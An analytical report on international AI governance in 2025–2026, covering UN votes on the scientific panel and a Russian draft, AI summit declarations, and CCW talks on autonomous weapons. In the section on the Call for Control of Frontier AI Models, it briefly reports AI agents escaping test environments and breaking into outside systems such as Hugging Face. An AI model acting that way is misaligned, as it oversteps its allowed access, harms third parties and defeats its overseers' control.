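The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI text. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only state to vote against it, according to the UN summary. American diplomats were therefore willing to stand alone that morning, but they chose not to do so over the AI panel until six months later.

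### The vote on the panel's members

Resolution 79/325 created the panel, but the Assembly had to appoint its 40 members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. Three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the list. The Assembly was due to approve the list on 12 February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote.

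The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with like-minded countries instead (AP, 2026).

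The panel already existed by February, so the argument about overreach came too late to prevent its creation. Rejecting the list of proposed members would have left the panel empty until the Secretary-General proposed others. The objection to handing over authority also doesn't fit well with the panel's work, since it writes assessments of existing research and has no power over any government or company. The American position makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN become the usual place for governments to discuss AI rules.

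Only Paraguay voted with the United States against the list. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did Russia, China and many developing countries. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all, and so did Mexico.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, a Russian specialist in AI regulation, because of his links to Russian state institutions. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without voting against the other 39. According to the UN account of the meeting, Ukraine explained its abstention after the vote and joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

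The list won 98% of the votes cast, with 117 in favor, but only 121 of the Assembly's 193 members were recorded as taking part. Some of the other 72 were probably absent, and some may have lost their vote because they owed too much to the UN. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get their votes back. The missing states can't be counted as supporters or opponents, but they could not have changed the result. If all 72 had voted no, the list would still have passed by 117 to 74.

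The General Assembly's appointment of the members was an internal UN decision, so the American vote against the list had no legal effect on it. The members, including two Americans and two Chinese, began their three-year terms that day.

### The Russian draft

Russia brought its draft to the Second Committee in the autumn of 2026, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The title expressed support for the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue. Russia said the draft was meant to take stock of their first year and let member states confirm that they backed both.

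The 13 paragraphs went further. They affirmed a central role for the UN in discussions of non-military AI and called for the transfer of technology to developing countries. They also addressed "digital sovereignty" and human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and opposed the concentration of AI in a few states and companies.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions and dates the vote to 25 November. Russian outlets citing their country's UN mission report 42 abstentions and date it to 24 November. The earlier date is right, because Russian reports of the result were published before midnight in New York on the 24th. The number of abstentions remains in dispute but does not affect the result.

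The opponents objected for different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, probably referring to the draft's language on open-source AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The UK said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.

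Russia had heard most of this during the negotiations. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the complaints concerned parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and too much attention to open-source technology. He said that Russia had removed the most problematic passages, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). He denied that Moscow had wanted to split the consensus and said that some states had refused to put development aid and worries about concentration into a resolution. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions.

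Chumakov's explanation is only partly convincing. Western governments had accepted China's resolution on AI capacity in 2024, so they do not reject every text about helping developing countries. The EU had also voted for the panel that the draft claimed to support. The EU and the United States were on the same side in November, but the EU objected to Russia reopening an agreed arrangement, while the United States objected to the arrangement itself.

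But the division also predates the Russian draft. In the three contested votes on the 2024 technology resolution for which the UN summary gives both totals, the counts were 100 to 66, 107 to 57 and 115 to 51, with never more than five abstentions. The 2026 vote on Russia's draft was 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Russia's text therefore met about the usual amount of opposition, though not necessarily from the same states, and lost many of the usual supporters.

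Statements by two developing countries suggest why. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue, a point close to the EU's. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar also voted yes. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real role in creating AI and writing its rules.

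The committee approved 13 texts that day and took recorded votes on 12 of them. The United States opposed one on sand and dust storms because the text referred to meetings in Tehran. A vote on an AI text is therefore less unusual in 2026 than it would have been two years earlier. The AI vote stood out for the size of its minority, since the storms text passed by 179 votes to 3 and a trade text by 134 to 3.

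#### How secure the majority is

The draft received 79 of the 136 votes cast for or against, or 58%. It passed with ten more votes than the 69 needed for a simple majority, although only about two-fifths of UN members voted for it.

Two-thirds of the 136 votes cast is 91, which leaves the draft 12 votes short of the threshold for important questions. Russia could close that gap if 12 states switched from no to yes. If the extra votes came from abstainers, the total cast would also rise, and Russia would need 35 more supporters to reach 114 against 57. A two-thirds rule therefore requires about three times as many new supporters when they come from abstainers rather than opponents, though opponents are harder to persuade.

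The draft needs only a simple majority in the plenary too. To defeat it, opponents would have to turn 23 abstainers into no votes or persuade 12 supporters to switch sides, and governments rarely change their votes in such numbers within a few weeks. The plenary is due to consider the draft in December, and no outlet had reported a vote by 5 December.

If the plenary adopts the text, it will be a recommendation, like the four before it. Russia and its supporters will be able to quote its wording in later negotiations, but delegations that oppose the wording can point out that 57 states voted against the text in committee, as the UK has already begun to do.

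### What the Global Dialogue can decide

Resolution 79/325 makes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a place for governments and others to discuss the subject and build consensus, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its annual report there. The Dialogue cannot adopt resolutions, and the co-chairs' summary of its first session does not bind any government.

An earlier, stronger draft of resolution 79/325 proposed a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would have met twice a year, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a project that tracks digital diplomacy. The Plenary would have discussed the panel's work, elected ten members of the committee that chooses the panel, and set the date and place of the next Dialogue. As a subsidiary body, it would normally have followed the Assembly's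 committee rules and decided by simple majority, giving states a permanent forum on AI in which they could outvote one another.

Negotiators dropped the proposal. The next revision, published in June 2025, gave fewer details about both the panel and the Dialogue, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the final text, the whole Assembly appoints the panel and hears from it up to twice a year in an informal exchange with no vote. If states want to take a decision based on the Dialogue, they have to bring it to the Assembly as a separate resolution.

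Some delegations resented Russia's use of the co-chairs' summary because quoting it in a draft resolution could make the quoted sentences the Assembly's own words. Governments could tolerate a summary they had not negotiated because it had no official standing. The sponsor of a resolution chooses which sentences to quote. Other delegations can propose amendments, but they start from the sponsor's selection.

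The next co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" that would feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that opens in September 2027. That review is probably the separate process that the EU accused Russia of trying to influence.

Resolution 79/325 does not provide for a vote on the common understandings, so in practice the co-chairs will need something close to consensus. The United States rejects the whole process, and Russia and the EU disagree about its purpose. The co-chairs could keep the common understandings very general, or they could fall back on another summary, which would leave the Dialogue roughly where it was after Geneva.

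Only the Assembly could give the Dialogue a third session. This would take a simple majority, so even the 79 votes that Russia gathered in November would be enough if no more than 78 states voted against. Paying for the meetings from the UN's budget, however, would need a two-thirds majority.

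## How AI summits produce declarations

Governments at an AI summit don't vote on the declaration. Each one decides whether to put its name on the text, and the others can publish it even if some decline. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a text that wins a vote is adopted in the name of the whole body, including the governments that voted against it.

### Signing or staying out

The host government writes the first draft and sends it to the guests' sherpas, the officials who prepare a leader's summits. The sherpas propose changes, which the host can refuse. A guest's only threat is to withhold its signature, and hosts take that threat more seriously from the United States or China than from Iceland. Large states therefore have more influence over the wording, much as they did in multilateral trade rounds, although every guest has the same formal right to sign or not.

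The five-state model from the discussion of consensus illustrates the host's choice. If each state signs any text it prefers to having no rule, a text of strength 20 gets five signatures, one of 80 gets four and one of 120 gets three. Consensus would limit the text to a strength of 20, but a summit host can publish one of 80 without the most reluctant state's signature.

Whether the host should do so depends on which state is missing. If three-quarters of the relevant compute is in the reluctant state, the text with strength 80 scores only 20 on the earlier measure of strength times compute covered, the same as the weak text that everyone signs. A host that wants every government to sign will choose the weak text. This comparison assumes that governments keep the commitments they sign.

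Hosts rarely publish their drafts, so outsiders mostly have to compare one summit's text with the next to see what has been lost.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

| Summit | Signatories | Main absences | Weaker or missing provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29, including the EU | Russia | Governments would coordinate their risk policies only "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 on the leaders' declaration, including the EU; 28 on a ministers' statement | China | Ministers left risk thresholds for later |
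| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day | United States, United Kingdom | No mention of the thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary industry measures in place of safety commitments |
| Geneva, planned for June 2027 | | | |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments could agree on that warning because they promised little in response. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and accepted that national policies might differ. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise, according to the Canadian outlet The Logic.

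*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Seoul leaders' declaration had a much smaller and mostly Western group of signatories. Ministers from a wider group then endorsed a more specific statement. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China did not sign either text.

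By the Paris summit, the subject had shifted away from safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, still called it the third summit on AI safety, but neither the Paris nor the Seoul title used the word, as The Logic noted. The Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Canadian government's release of the text, lists the leaders' priorities, including access for poorer countries, market concentration, jobs and the environment. The passage on safety, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* reproduces, commends the two earlier summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments launched there. In diplomatic drafting, "notes" is among the weakest ways to acknowledge something. The statement does not mention the Seoul thresholds.

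The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatories on the day, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Cutting the passages on international cooperation might have won over Washington, but it would have strengthened the British objection. The UK may also have had reasons it did not give. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that its spokesperson told reporters only that the country would sign what was in its national interest.

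A major state's absence from a declaration matters most when carrying it out depends on that state. The Paris statement listed three practical results: a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on the job market. Other governments could run all of these without the United States. If the leaders had agreed on tests for frontier models, most of the companies concerned would have been outside the agreement because the United States was not part of it.

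The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi declaration after declining to sign the Paris one, whose wording France had kept despite their objections. China also endorsed the New Delhi text. India, which had co-organised the Paris summit, published wording that nearly everyone could accept. The declaration presents its initiatives as voluntary and non-binding and relies heavily on industry-led measures for security, and the American government could support it with little change to its own policy. Neither declaration placed any duty on developers.

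Switzerland will face the same choice in Geneva, about a month after the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York. Some of the same governments will have just debated the Dialogue's "common understandings". That debate could give the Swiss hosts agreed language to borrow or show them which subjects to avoid.

### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

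In February 2023 the United States presented a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which included a promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that the United States published with its first group of endorsing states that November omitted this promise, and more than 50 states eventually endorsed the shorter text. Governments later put almost the same promise into the Seoul Blueprint, but China, one of the main nuclear powers, declined to endorse that document.

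### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of leaders issued a one-page appeal on AI instead of a summit text. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published it as the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week began in New York. Støre said they were responding to concerns expressed by representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had also reported break-ins by their models.

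*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the official text from the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

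The leaders asked companies to make testing mandatory in their own protocols, but no leader promised a law requiring it, and they named no thresholds. Newspapers were therefore only partly right to present this as a demand for mandatory testing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the institution. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter a country's nuclear facilities because that country has agreed to inspections. An AI inspectorate would need the same consent.

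Early reports gave between 20 and 22 signatory countries. The Finnish page lists 22 leaders, including both Finland's president and prime minister and the European Commission's von der Leyen, so the first list covers 20 states and the Commission. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list remains open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, so one more state may have joined.

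The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not join the appeal, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. President Trump spoke against the appeal's main idea the next day, telling the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). If the leaders had needed consensus in New York, the United States could have blocked the appeal.

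The other signatories gave up little by signing. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the joint statement from its summit that month backed a pro-growth approach to AI. Three months later they signed an appeal for international oversight. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a government would probably have hesitated to sign both texts if it had expected either to be binding.

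Campaigners wanted governments to act at home instead of waiting for an institution. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals but asked every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for harm, and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). A licensing law would bind a developer that wants to sell in the country, whereas the leaders' appeals depend on the developer's goodwill.

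### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video. Heads of state and government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Those eight countries and France were the only states that signed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also attended, but neither the United States nor China signed.

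The leaders signed the text on 9 November as the Paris Call, and the Dutch government published it the next day as the Paris Declaration. The official copies differ slightly in the states and companies they list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine states, but omits Sakana AI of Japan, leaving nine companies.

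In the host's own copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in the Dutch copy, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy omits verification. Canada's page went up about an hour before the Élysée's, so the French may have added the word late, or someone may have copied an older draft. Verification would mean checking whether developers do what they promise, which the September appeal also proposed as one of the jobs of a new institution. A treaty's official depositary keeps an authentic text that settles such questions, but nobody has that task for a declaration unless the host takes it on.

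Companies signed the same document as governments, whereas in Seoul in May 2024 they had made their safety commitments in a separate one. The nine on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta are absent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and so is every Chinese developer. Three of the largest American AI companies made a promise to foreign governments that their own government declined to join.

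| | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 20 states and the European Commission on the first official list | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers build mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use |
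| International body | Explore an institution that sets standards and enables verification | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Governments and companies align how they classify incidents, and share early warnings |

The Paris text is weaker on testing. Developers support evaluation "where appropriate" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets in a few outside testers on its own terms may not need to change anything. The text also replaces the proposed institution with a question about whether a mechanism would be useful. Unlike the September appeal, this text had to be acceptable to the companies that would carry it out, which probably explains some of the difference.

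It goes further than the September appeal in other places. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models even before release. The shutdown commitment matters because several of the summer's break-ins happened during testing. Signatories will also publish evaluation results in a common format in a public repository, unless the findings are sensitive. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Outsiders can check whether the repository exists and whether a government has opened a channel, whereas they can't check most summit promises made since Bletchley.

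The declaration's strongest sentence commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Its force depends on what those authorities require. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues describe. An American developer can comply strictly with a voluntary framework without accepting any duty. The declaration would require more of the same developer in a country with binding standards, but the law there would already apply.

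Stanciuc also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked teeth, and that it set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but said it would fail without regulators to follow it up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Both criticisms describe the text fairly, but how much they matter depends on what governments do with it.

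### Whether declarations harden over time

Summit texts have not grown steadily firmer, although defenders of summits often argue that a soft text is a first step toward firmer commitments. Ministers promised to work on risk thresholds in 2024. The thresholds were absent from the Paris statement in 2025, returned without numbers in the September 2026 appeal, and were absent again from the declaration signed in Paris that November. The firmer language of September 2026 followed a series of AI break-ins, which probably did more to produce it than the previous three years of declarations.

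The British government announced its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, a few days before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own during the summit. Neither institute can therefore be a result of the Bletchley Declaration, though both governments may have timed their announcements for the event. Canada and the UK later agreed that their institutes would cooperate, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes this as building on the declaration. That is weak evidence of the declaration's influence, because ministers often cite earlier texts and two close allies would probably have cooperated without the declaration.

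A better example is the international network of these institutes. Leaders in Seoul attached a statement of intent on safety science to their declaration, and governments launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Participants in Paris in November 2026 recognised the network under its newer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as a way to make test results comparable. Each step refers to the one before, and officials now do joint work they had not done before.

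The institutes' testing seems to depend less on declarations. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 and later renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Tanner and colleagues, the center still agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements depend on the companies' cooperation.

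The international scientific report on AI safety has the clearest origin in a summit. Governments at Bletchley backed a report on the state of the science, and the British chair set out its mandate in a statement issued alongside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, the first full edition just before Paris and the second just before New Delhi. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, originated in the Global Digital Compact instead.

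The military AI summits led to a UN General Assembly resolution sponsored by the first two hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The hosts had already worked out much of the argument and gathered supporters at the summits. More states supported the ideas as a result, but the resolution did not make them legally binding.

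Binding laws are harder to trace to the summits. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after hosting the Seoul summit, but its legislators had been debating versions of it for years. California's 2025 law on frontier developers has a clearer link, because the safety plans it requires resemble those that companies promised in Seoul. The EU signed the Paris statement in 2025, but in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

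Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued after the September appeal that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could do both, since a declaration does not prevent prosecutors from acting. His objection is strongest against governments that sign an appeal for mandatory testing but don't enforce the laws they already have.

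## Autonomous weapons: what happens when consensus blocks a treaty

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than any other AI subject has spent in a consensus forum. Under the CCW's practice, any one party can block a decision, whereas a summit host can publish a declaration without the governments that object to it. In November 2026, most parties wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the parties as a whole agreed only to write a text by 2028 and left open whether it will be binding.

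### The convention and its expert group

Governments concluded the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983, according to UN News' *Experts wrap up Geneva session on inhumane weapons treaty* (2005). The framework treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and each party can accept or decline each of its five protocols.

Consensus has produced a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before. In 1995 the parties prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. By May 2026 that protocol had 111 parties, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia and China all joined, and they gave up little by doing so because no major army depended on the weapon.

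Armies already want autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, so the operator may not know which target a weapon will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a human makes those decisions, and that an autonomous weapon need not use AI. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. The dispute in Geneva is over whether they also need specific prohibitions.

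Experts from the parties met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference, in 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, could not agree on rules, notably because Russia and the United States opposed them, as Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reported at the time. When the group reconvened in March 2022, Russia blocked its discussions, according to *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

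In 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could both accept the phrase.

Russia also used procedure to limit who could take part. At the annual meeting in November 2023, it objected to the participation of observers, such as campaign groups. The parties then held the whole meeting in "informal mode" and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties met informally again, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections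 to Civil Society* (2024). By November 2025, the parties were struggling to find anyone willing to preside over the next review conference. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), and Julien Thöni, the Swiss disarmament ambassador, eventually took the post.

Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW parties.

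### The elements of September 2026

The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had kept delegations working on a single "rolling text" since 2024.

The report contains the first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The description covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without the operator intervening. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

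Delegations had argued for years about the word "lethal". According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, most wanted to delete it, but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. The chair's December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), did not require loss of life and expressly included systems used only to injure people or destroy objects. The agreed description is closer to what those four countries wanted, but it is still fairly broad because it depends on what a system can do.

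*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, identifies another change. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the term to parts that a weapon needs to work. The final phrase, "operating together", could also cover a distant sensor that feeds data into an attack. The chair told delegations that the new wording had the same meaning and avoided terms they understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same and expects the question to return in any negotiation.

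The other elements concern how states use such weapons. States should operate them under a responsible human chain of command and limit the kinds of target, the duration and the area of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to the machine.

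Delegations disagreed about how much the report had achieved. France told the preparatory meeting a week later that it contained clear prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, had found draft prohibitions in the July version and urged states not to weaken the text (ICRC, 2026). In a paper for the November conference, the ICRC concluded that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict had wide support but did not reach the final text. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

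The ICRC's reading is more convincing. A sentence that forbids using an autonomous weapon against civilians repeats a rule that already applies to all weapons. The two bans the ICRC seeks, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, would add to the law, but neither survived the negotiations.

At the preparatory meeting, the parties also still disagreed about the next step. According to the UN's machine-generated transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time and technical subgroups. Panama offered to cut the meetings to five days a year if the parties were only going to repeat themselves.

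### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties came to Geneva on 16 November 2026 with incompatible proposals. In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text because states could revise it easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a binding protocol within a year, as did campaigners. A compromise in the conference papers would have allowed two years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

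| Proposal | Text to write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
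| Decision adopted | Instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The conference stalled before it reached these proposals. *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026) reported the day before the opening that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observers speak. On the Monday morning, Russia objected to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. This blocked the agenda and stopped the formal session before noon, and six hours later Thöni was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

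Talks continued, but the objection moved most of them behind closed doors for the rest of the week. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not carry out their five-yearly review of how the convention and its protocols were working.

By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its membership, more than the two-thirds normally needed to adopt a text at a treaty conference. But nobody could call a vote, so the majority could win over the objectors only by making concessions.

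Magnus Løvold, who followed the drafts closely, works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed the compromise for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its operative parts were all in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", which would mainly have restated existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework.

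The talks ran past their Friday deadline. During the night, delegates replaced the promise of a protocol with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding" elements. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

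Russia did most of the objecting in public, but it may not have been alone. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a negotiation. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that nobody was innocent and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, named both the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. Public accounts mentioned Israel even less, though it had voted against negotiations in New York three weeks earlier. Under consensus, one open objection is enough to block a decision, so a government with the same view can stay quiet and avoid blame.

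### What the new mandate allows

The decision, as Løvold quotes it in English, instructs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, which used the adopted version on the UN disarmament office's website, the instrument is to set out how the principles of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its 2028 report must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

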